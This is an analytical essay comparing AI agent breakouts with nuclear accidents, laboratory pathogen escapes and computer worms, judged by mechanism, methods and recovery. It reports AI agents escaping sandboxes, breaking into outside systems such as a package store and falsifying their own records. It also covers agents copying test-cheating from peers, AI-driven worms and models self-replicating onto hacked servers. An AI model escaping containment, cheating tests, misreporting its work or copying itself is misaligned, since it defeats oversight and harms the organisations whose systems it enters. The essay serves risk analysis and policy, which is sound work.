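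American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the industry's own "policing" group. The institute's inspectors visit plants and tell the operators how they compare with the best. The NRC also regulated the plants itself. It could shut a plant down, and after the accident it expanded a programme that stationed at least two of its own inspectors at each plant.

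Nuclear operators also had less to lose than AI companies by sharing information about failures. Most American utilities at the time did not compete for customers because each sold electricity in its own territory, so a company could tell others about a faulty valve without losing an advantage. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an honest account of how an agent escaped may reveal how they trained it. Even so, OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and it found some.

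Sharing can also fail between countries. According to the IAEA, the Chernobyl accident showed that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need for better operator training, in the seven years between the accidents. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) attributes the safety of existing reactors to decades of work, including extensive trial and error. A reactor design can stay in service for decades, and a lesson learned at one plant still applies to the next. Frontier models go out of date within about two years, so AI companies have far less time to learn from one model before they depend on another.

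### Judged by the three tests

A reactor accident and an AI escape can both involve growth that outpaces the people in charge, and operators have misread their instruments in both. Under the mechanism test, they differ mainly in that an AI can respond to its operators' plans, while a reactor cannot. Chernobyl's emergency rods made the accident worse at first, and would have done so whatever the operators expected. Engineers can discuss a weak valve beside the reactor without changing how the valve behaves. By contrast, the agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face because they expected a check that OpenAI had never built.

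The methods test depends on the same difference. The indicator at Three Mile Island misled the staff because it showed that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. Once engineers understood this, they could correct the design in every plant. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records. Better records would help, but an agent, unlike a valve, might learn to falsify those too.

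Nuclear accidents have so far been harder to recover from. Workers were still disposing of contaminated water at Three Mile Island in 1993, and the new steel shelter over the ruins at Chernobyl has to last at least a century. July's attack left nothing comparable behind. But nuclear contamination fades over time. For example, the radioactive iodine that got into children's milk after Chernobyl loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Stolen model weights would not decay and, unlike fallout, could be copied repeatedly.

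## How does it compare with a germ escaping from a laboratory?

A germ is the older hazard most like an escaped AI because it reproduces, changes as it spreads and needs nobody to run it. Fallout, by contrast, travels only as far as wind and water carry it. Joe Borelli, a former New York politician, made the comparison with germs in the Washington Examiner article *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), calling the summer's breakouts AI's own version of "lab leaks".

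### One case can become a million

For a disease, the multiplication factor is the average number of people each patient infects. Suppose it is 2 and each round of infection takes five days. One patient then leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round and about a million in the twentieth, a hundred days after the start. Growth slows when people isolate themselves, get vaccinated or become immune. A germ can keep spreading as long as it reaches people who can catch it, unlike a runaway reactor, which soon wrecks its own core.

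Many releases die out, because the first patient may happen to infect nobody. If the number of people each patient infects varies purely by chance around an average of 2, about one outbreak in five dies out. The others grow until something stops them. A few harmless escapes are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, considers a case in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the procedures halve the harm, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by only about a month.

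### Matching the room to the germ

American laboratories use four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 2 adds restricted access and special cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air. Level 3 is for germs that cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis. It adds sealed surfaces and two sets of self-closing doors. At level 4, which covers Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed to a sealed cabinet.

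Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, and put Claude Opus 4 at level 3. But a biosafety level describes how a laboratory keeps a germ in, whereas Anthropic's level 3 was mainly meant to stop people from misusing the model or stealing its weights. Virologists also know from past outbreaks what Ebola does, but the developer of a new model has to use tests to estimate what it can do, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

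The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, retells the AI breakouts as a series of virus leaks and imagines the public demanding outside oversight. She writes that her own field is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies regulate themselves. This slightly overstates the contrast, since California already has a frontier AI law. But no AI company needs the kind of permission that some virologists now need. According to *Five Things* (2026), a new American order requires potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make germs more harmful or contagious, to have an independent body's approval.

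### How germs have got out

Rasmussen also says that virologists are not allowed to take catastrophic risks, but dangerous germs have escaped from laboratories many times. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents, a few of them deliberate.

In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, a year after the world's last natural case. She worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and seems never to have gone in. Nobody has established how the virus reached her.

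The following year, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet weapons plant at Sverdlovsk. Workers had removed a filter for cleaning, and because of a misunderstanding the plant ran without it. Manheim and Lewis report more than 100 deaths, though American scientists who investigated in the 1990s could document only 66. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the outbreak ended by itself.

SARS spreads between people. It killed nearly 800 in the epidemic that ended in July 2003, and over the following year it escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. In Singapore, it had contaminated samples of West Nile virus that a student was using. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it in a level 4 laboratory, the most secure kind. In Beijing, researchers were working with supposedly inactivated virus. Two of them fell ill, and the mother of one died. Manheim and Lewis found sources reporting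 either 6 or 11 further infections.

In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and other farm animals, escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England where two laboratories shared a drainage system. One laboratory treated its waste with citric acid, which everyone knew was not enough, and relied on a second treatment further along. Nobody had properly inspected or maintained the old pipes in between, and they very probably leaked. Farmers had to slaughter herds at four sites, and restrictions on meat exports lasted for months.

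The largest suspected escape, and the most disputed, is an H1N1 influenza virus that appeared in 1977. It was almost identical to strains from the 1950s. Influenza normally changes a good deal in twenty years, so the virus had probably been kept frozen. Manheim and Lewis are nearly certain that people reintroduced it, but they can't say whether through a laboratory accident, a trial of a live vaccine or a deliberate release. The virus infected millions, and its descendants circulated until 2009.

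People caused most of the laboratory incidents whose causes are known. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, which attributed 69.3% to procedural errors by staff. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* describes a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that also found human error to be the main danger. Gryphon estimated that a person was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. In Canada, where laboratories must report exposures, Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, counted 63 confirmed incidents in 2023, affecting 85 people. The most common incidents involved needles and other sharp objects.

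These figures cover only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A review of the medical literature had found just three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events. They also cite a finding that most laboratory infections have no obvious direct cause. AI developers can more easily find incidents they missed, because they can search old records of what their agents did, as Anthropic did in July. A germ leaves no such record, so a laboratory may never learn that one has escaped.

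The germ escapes at Sverdlovsk and Pirbright resemble the incident with the misconfigured network at Irregular, because in each case a barrier was missing or broken and the hazard went through. None of the germ escapes resembles the takeover of OpenAI's package store, in which the AI system searched for a hole in the barrier.

### What Asilomar decided

The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 had to plan for organisms that did not yet exist. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped his plan to put the combined DNA into living bacteria after colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread cancer. Other researchers feared that new genes might turn laboratory bacteria into novel pathogens (Michigan Public, 2025). In a letter of July 1974, Berg and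 others asked for a voluntary pause in two types of experiment, including those that gave bacteria new kinds of drug resistance (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that scientists should build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels of containment. For minimal risk, staff would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. For high risk, they would need air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of all waste. Some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs, had to wait because no available containment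 was good enough. Scientists would start with the strictest precautions and relax them as they learned more.

The more original idea at Asilomar was to weaken the organism itself. Berg and colleagues thought that walls and careful procedures could "reduce but not eliminate" the chance of a leak, so they wanted bacteria that could not survive in nature, carrying DNA that could not move into other species. They also insisted that anyone relying on such "disarmed" organisms test them rigorously first.

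They were right to insist, because disabled bacteria can survive outside the laboratory. The usual way to disable a bacterium was to delete a gene that it needed to make some nutrient, so that it would starve if it escaped. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that wild bacteria in guts and sewers still make the nutrient and release it when they break open, and that the disabled strains can live on it. *Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* reports a similar result from 2015. Bacteria that could not make the vitamin biotin needed a supplement in one laboratory medium, but they grew without it in media made from blood and soil. Researchers have since made bacteria that depend on synthetic chemicals not found in nature.

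### What would a disarmed AI be?

The closest match to a bacterium that starves outside the laboratory is a model that can run only on its developer's machines. Large models are already close to this, because they need specialised chips that few people own. But anyone with money or stolen passwords can get time on such chips, just as a bacterium can find its missing nutrient in the outside world. Developers could strengthen the restriction by encrypting the weights so that only particular processors could read them. This would be more like making a bacterium depend on a synthetic chemical, and it would work until somebody extracted the key.

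Developers could also remove a dangerous ability, for instance by leaving material about hacking out of a model's training data. But an agent with internet access might look up some of what it lacks, much as the crippled bacteria fed on their neighbours.

A bacterium that has been weakened so it can't survive outside the laboratory can still copy a piece of DNA in a flask. It is harder to make an AI model safe in this way, because the useful ability is often the dangerous one. A model that can't find flaws in software would be less dangerous if it escaped, but it also couldn't help repair them.

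### Did the fears prove right?

The accidents that the scientists at Asilomar feared have not happened so far. Grace quotes Berg as saying that hundreds of millions of experiments had caused no documented harm to public health, and that the people who had seen no risk were correct. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, came to think the whole exercise was a mistake. Berg defended it, saying that nobody had data at the time.

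Eminent scientists were alarmed about recombinant DNA and the danger turned out to be very small, so people who think the fear of AI is exaggerated can fairly cite this case. But the danger was small for reasons specific to biology. Microbes had been picking up one another's DNA all along, so the experiments were less novel than they looked. Church adds that almost any change to a wild organism makes it less fit to survive. Neither reason applies to AI models, which have no long natural history of harmless escapes and which developers deliberately make more capable with each version. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, whereas in 1975 nobody could cite an accident with recombinant DNA.

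Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda because they felt they had little useful to say about them. The Soviet Union later used recombinant DNA to engineer such weapons, so deliberate misuse turned out to be a bigger problem than the accidents the meeting had planned for.

### Blind search and directed search

Germs get past defences by changing, but they don't choose the change. In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus that kills them. Most cultures had few or no survivors, and some had a great many. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to become resistant, the numbers should have been similar. They varied because the resistance came from chance mutations before the virus was added, and a mutation early in a culture's growth left many resistant descendants.

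Mutations are random, but a culture can hold so many bacteria that some get around a safeguard by chance. *Safety Aspects of Genetically Modified Lactic Acid Bacteria* gives the US National Institutes of Health's standard for acceptable containment as fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so at that rate 10,000 could escape. If a second, unrelated safeguard fails just as rarely, only one cell in 10 million billion should get past both, or one per 10,000 litres. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* accordingly treats dependence on a nutrient as one of several layers of containment.

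Engineers can multiply the rates like this because a mutation that defeats one safeguard makes the bacterium no better at defeating the other. It is unsafe to assume the same of an agent. Bacteria adapt over generations, but when OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, it turned to the package store within the same attempt. Agents also used what they gained at one barrier, such as a password, to get past the next. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, says a long task can create new risks as it goes on. He therefore recommends that developers reassess an agent whenever it gains a new capability, and not only at the start.

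A germ's offspring inherit a successful change, which gives germs one advantage over today's AI agents. An agent's discovery does not alter the model's weights, so it is lost when the run ends unless the agent has written it down or the developer later trains a model on a record of the run.

### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents that read one another's work can pass on behaviour without anything like a gene. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

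Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

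In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The spread of cheating differs from an epidemic in several ways, although it looks like one on a chart. Agents could start cheating without seeing another agent cheat. Of 68 lone agents that read a sentence explaining that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty shared file and no such sentence. Cheating also spread more easily when it was approved, whereas approval doesn't affect how infectious a virus is. Exposure to cheating had no clear lasting effect either. A new agent given only the previous agent's notes cheated on a new problem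 39% of the time if the previous agent had seen a cheat, and 32% of the time if it had not. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Some agents seemed immune. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from honest agents worked somewhat like a vaccine and, like most vaccines, worked better before exposure. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated when the record showed that it had been accepted.

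Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, so 94% may not be the rate in other settings. Vaid also notes that the record may have shown the agents how to cheat as well as making cheating seem allowed, because a teammate's cheat was the only working code they could see. Both explanations fit the July attack, in which agents with impossible targets read about a way forward on a message board and noted that their peers were already taking it. Both also suggest that it would help to stop rewarding the first cheat, a remedy that would not work against influenza.

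### Accidents that nobody could call back

Germs also copy themselves and need no operator, so these traits alone would not make an escaped AI a new class of danger under the mechanism test. Germs cannot, however, notice a barrier and plan a way round it.

That ability matters for the methods test too. Biosafety depends heavily on people following procedures, and the record suggests that more care would prevent most escapes. A laboratory can also measure how often its weakened bacteria survive and expect the same rate under the same conditions. A developer has less reason to trust a measured breakout rate, because the next agent may try something no earlier agent tried.

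Pathogens met the recovery test long before AI did. Some releases could be reversed with enough effort. In 1971 a Soviet weapons test spread smallpox to a ship and then to a city on the Aral Sea. According to Manheim and Lewis, the authorities stopped the outbreak by quarantining thousands of people, halting traffic and vaccinating more than 50,000. Nobody stopped the 1977 influenza. If it came from a research or vaccination accident, a technology had already caused a harm that spread around the world by itself and that its makers could not undo.

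Smallpox was easier to track down than an escaped AI might be, because almost every patient had a visible rash, while a copy of a model on a rented server has no such visible sign. The rash let health workers find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, and by 1980 they had eradicated the disease.

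## How does it compare with a computer worm?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anybody's help, whereas a computer virus spreads by attaching itself to other programs. A worm is more like an escaped AI than a germ is, because worms and AI systems are both software and can both get into a computer through flaws in other software. Worms have also been escaping their makers' control for nearly forty years.

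### An experiment that got away

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program onto the internet from a computer at MIT. According to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), the worm infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers within 24 hours. Both numbers are rough. Paul Graham, a programmer and friend of Morris, later wrote that he was there when someone guessed the size of the internet and then guessed that the worm had reached a tenth of it.

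Morris said he had meant no harm, and his program did not delete files. The damage came from a rule he had misjudged. When the program reached a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there and normally stopped if it found one. Morris worried that administrators would fake a running copy to keep the worm out, so he made it keep running one time in seven even when it found a copy. Copies arrived far more often than he expected, and one in seven was enough to overwhelm the machines. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that thousands of computers shut down as the program kept recopying itself and using up their resources. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the worm had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

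Other people stopped it. Keith Bostic of Berkeley and Gene Spafford of Purdue helped send out patches to repair the flawed software early the next morning, according to Purdue University. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded by founding the first Computer Emergency Response Team. According to Hochschule Offenburg, a German university, a court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,000 fine, and he is now a professor at MIT.

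Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, mentions a worm at Xerox, earlier than Morris's, that accidentally put computers out of action. Its makers had wanted to use idle machines overnight, and one morning they found about a hundred of them not working. That worm stayed on one company's network, whereas Morris's program reached strangers' computers across the United States.

### Larger worms and a weapon

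The fastest worm on record was probably SQL Slammer, which in January 2003 doubled its numbers every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the world's vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In 2017 WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine later that year, spread to companies around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. LLNL, an American government laboratory, points out that none of these worms matched the Morris worm's share of the internet, which now connects billions of devices.

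Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was also a weapon that spread past its target. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it to wreck centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. It infected about 100,000 other computers, many of them outside Iran. It did little harm to them because its destructive part ran only on equipment like that at Natanz and its designers had set it to stop spreading in 2012.

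Stuxnet weakens the case that an air gap is enough to prevent AI breakouts. The gap at Natanz failed because people carried files across it, and an isolated AI laboratory would also need to move software in and results out. But Stuxnet's designers had planned for its escape in a way that Morris had not, and the limits they built in worked.

### Why patching worked

The programmers who wrote these worms had to choose in advance which flaws to exploit, so a worm's multiplication factor depends on how many machines still have one of those flaws. If each infected machine tries ten others and two of them are vulnerable, the factor is 2 and the worm spreads. Once administrators have repaired three-quarters of the vulnerable machines, the factor is 0.5 and the worm dies out, even though many machines still have the flaw.

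Patching has never been a perfect defence. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others that administrators had already patched. Two months before WannaCry appeared, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry's first wave stopped largely by luck, when Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered a web address he had found in its code without knowing that this would switch the worm off. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later.

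Still, defenders knew what they had to repair. A worm that looked for a different way into each machine would take that advantage away.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes such a worm, built by a team led by the University of Toronto. The team released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

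On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, broke into 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and put working copies of itself on 20.4 (61.8%). Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Guan and colleagues give the same percentage for copies, but they write that the worm broke into 73.8% of the network. That figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of flaws identified, instead of by the 33 machines.

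Only 44% of attempts gained full control of a machine. The others failed mostly because the model chose a sensible attack but wrote faulty code for it. But different copies kept returning to the difficult machines, and often one of them succeeded.

The worm also exploited three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts, using public advisories it received while running. The model was following published information rather than discovering the flaws itself, but that may be enough for an attacker. Many organisations take weeks or months to install a patch, as WannaCry's victims did, and a worm that can use a new advisory within days would reach them before they did.

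The test network was much easier to attack than a real one. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and no defensive software was running. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the worm could find a few weak machines among many sound ones, or survive once somebody was looking for it. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors, so they did not show that the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. Guan and colleagues tested that separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

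The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half of a small network because the model had to work through hundreds of steps for each target. Slammer spread worldwide in the time this worm might have spent on part of one machine. Faster chips and better models will shorten the delay, but for now defenders have more time to respond to an AI worm than they had with some worms twenty years ago.

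### Models that copy themselves

The Toronto team was mainly interested in how far a worm could spread. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether a model could break into a server, copy its own weights there and start a working replica. Air, Volkov and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

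| Model | Working copies, as a share of runs in which the model did not refuse |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Leaving out refusals makes some success rates look higher. For instance, the larger Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But refusals are a weak protection, because anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, and Air and colleagues could often avoid refusals by rewording the task.

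In one run, the smaller Qwen model started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each new copy found and exploited a different flaw in the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened after the first instruction.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said the results were less dramatic than they sounded. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable machines. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks than about a model roaming the internet by itself.

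Air and colleagues concede most of this. Each target had one flaw that was easy to exploit, had no defences, and stored its login details where real websites rarely do. The agent also knew its target's address. These objections have been weaker for frontier models since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's systems, although the models' weights stayed where they were. The objections still apply to small open-weight models, which are the easiest to copy.

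Even at a success rate of 33%, the number of copies can grow. The multiplication factor exceeds one as soon as each copy can find more than three suitable targets. At a 6% success rate, each copy would need about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make that many attempts within a day. A shortage of targets would limit the spread, because each copy needs machines that it can both break into and run on.

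These tests measured what models can do when asked. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025. In a later, less reassuring experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting jobs on a shared piece of software. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the copies used self-replicating malware against one another. Attacking a rival with a worm is different from trying to spread one's own weights, but the experiment suggests that an agent may turn to self-copying software to finish an ordinary task.

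### What a copy needs in order to run

Morris's worm was small enough to run on almost any machine it could enter. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end graphics processors, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller one runs on a single processor for $1 or $2 an hour. Air and colleagues expect models of that size to fit on the best consumer graphics cards as well.

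A frontier model needs far more. One that takes up a terabyte would need at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. The processors also need fast connections to one another, so in practice they sit together in a data centre. Two servers with eight of these processors each can draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as about 16 average American homes. The owner pays for that electricity and usually has other work for the machines.

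An escaped frontier model would therefore have few places to hide. Watkins does not think a model as powerful as Mythos could replicate itself at present, and he expects that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine for organisations that work with AI, and that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Both points are fair. The transfer would stand out at an accountancy firm but might pass unnoticed at an AI laboratory, which would also have suitable processors. For years, criminals have used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and some victims found out only when they received the bill.

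Small models can hide on many more machines than frontier models can. Guan and colleagues note that graphics processors of the classes they used have shipped in the millions. Their worm could also spread to machines without a graphics processor, because copies there sent their queries to a copy that had one. In October, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) described an Anthropic experiment in which a program split itself among 15 Android TV boxes and drew a little computing power from each. Such boxes typically have two to four gigabytes of memory, so 15 together might hold a small model, but nothing close to a frontier one.

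The danger of a hidden copy therefore depends on how capable a small model can be. Today the models that could do the most damage are the hardest to hide. But a desktop computer may later be able to run a model as capable as one that needs a data centre this year.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Some researchers argue that better engineering could never solve the problem completely. The argument began with Cohen (1984), who proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

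A perfect virus detector cannot exist. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so the detector is wrong. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program spreads, so the detector is wrong again.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended the idea to a machine far more intelligent than any person. They started from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program runs another program and then harms people if that one stops. A procedure that could always tell whether the combined program would do harm could also always tell whether the program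 inside it would stop, which Turing had proved impossible. So no procedure can decide for every program whether it will cause harm. They argue that because a superintelligent machine could run any program, no one could be sure of containing it.

The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on what Alfonseca and colleagues mean by containment. They require a strategy that blocks the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act at all other times. A sandbox with no outside connection doesn't meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless contact with the outside. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Cohen made the same point about viruses in 1987, when he called isolation the only provably safe policy. He also thought isolation was unacceptable for people who want to benefit from one another's work, which is close to OpenAI's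 reason for connecting its package store to the internet.

The proofs also cover all possible programs, while an engineer has to contain only one. Cohen wrote in 1984 that any particular virus can be detected, although any particular detector can also be evaded. The task is easier still if a checker may raise false alarms, because it can then reject every program it cannot verify as safe. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) describes a related check on security risks that is decidable for a large class of program behaviour.

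The busy beaver problem, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows that a question can be undecidable in general and still have an answer in a particular case. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 nobody knew the answer even for programs with five internal states, because researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online group of mathematicians and amateurs settled every remaining five-state case, and a computer checked the proof.

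It is still impractical to prove that a large AI model is safe, because the model has vastly more parts than a five-state program and its behaviour depends on a world that nobody can fully describe. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already confidently run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That worry about intelligence is reasonable, but undecidability adds little to it, since the same theorem applies to ordinary programs such as word processors.

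### A new class of threat?

Guan and colleagues call their AI worm a "qualitatively new class of security threat", but under the mechanism test, much of what makes it frightening is old. Morris's program spread without an operator in 1988, and its author could not stop it. Viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection are also decades old. Earlier worms could not, however, work out a new attack for each machine. Skilled intruders have always done that, but their time is expensive, so they have concentrated on valuable targets. Guan and colleagues are right that an AI worm could combine an intruder's flexibility with a worm's low cost, which is new for software.

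The phrase is harder to defend under the methods test. Patching one flaw would no longer stop the worm, which is a real loss. But Guan and colleagues also recommend dividing a network into small sections, requiring proof of identity for every request, and removing unneeded software, all of which are well-established defences. Their experiment deliberately left these out, so it could not show that they fail. The worm sometimes rewrote its own code when an attack failed, but the containment barriers ran outside the machines it could control, and it never left the laboratory. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the worm ran on a weak model and was surrounded by easier targets.

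Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in *Import AI 467* (2026) that people might have to release AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Somebody tried a crude version in 2003 with Welchia, a worm that removed another worm called Blaster and installed the missing patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's network and Air Canada's check-in desks. An agent with better judgement might do less damage, but its makers would still be deliberately releasing the kind of program they fear.

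The Toronto worm could be harder to clean up than its predecessors. Once a machine had the right patch, WannaCry could not return through the same flaw, but an adaptive worm might return through another. Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies could retake cleaned machines. Cohen foresaw this kind of reinfection in 1984, and thought removal would probably require either shutting down some services or spreading a cure faster than the infection. For now, defenders have one advantage they lacked against Morris's worm, because every copy of the Toronto worm depends on a machine with a suitable graphics processor. If defenders found and disconnected all of those machines, the remaining copies could no longer devise new attacks.

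## Is a danger that pursues goals new?

The Toronto worm could try another attack when one failed because it had an instruction to spread and a model that could work out other ways to do so. A reactor or a germ has no such aim. Many people who consider AI a new sort of danger do so mainly because it can pursue a goal.

### The argument from goals

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

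1. An AI agent pursues an objective, in the sense that it picks the actions it expects to bring about some result.
2. Barriers get in the way of many different objectives, including harmless ones.
3. A capable agent that meets a barrier searches for a way past it.
4. The chance of an escape therefore depends on what the guards do and how the agent responds, so it is not a fixed rate like the failure rate of a valve.

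Suppose a guard watches a fence for the first five minutes of every hour. If a cow wanders through a gap at a random moment, the guard has a one in twelve chance of seeing it, and watching for ten minutes doubles that chance. A prisoner who has learned the timetable will cross at half past the hour, and the guard will miss him no matter how carefully the guard watches at the usual time. If the guard instead watches for five minutes of each hour at unpredictable times, his chance of seeing the prisoner is also one in twelve.

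### How the argument developed

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also observed that good players exploit the habits of the opponent they face rather than preparing for a perfect one, and that a machine that learns from its games can start to do the same.

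In his paper, Wiener warned about machines pursuing objectives that people give them, although ABC News summarised this as a warning about machines that seek their own. A bottle factory set to maximise production, for example, could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it. Wiener wanted people to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they really desired.

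The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system's goals can lead it to resist control. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable one would try to prevent that. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources that helped it play. He predicted that such systems would treat barriers to rewriting their own code "as problems to solve". The same reasoning applies to a sandbox.

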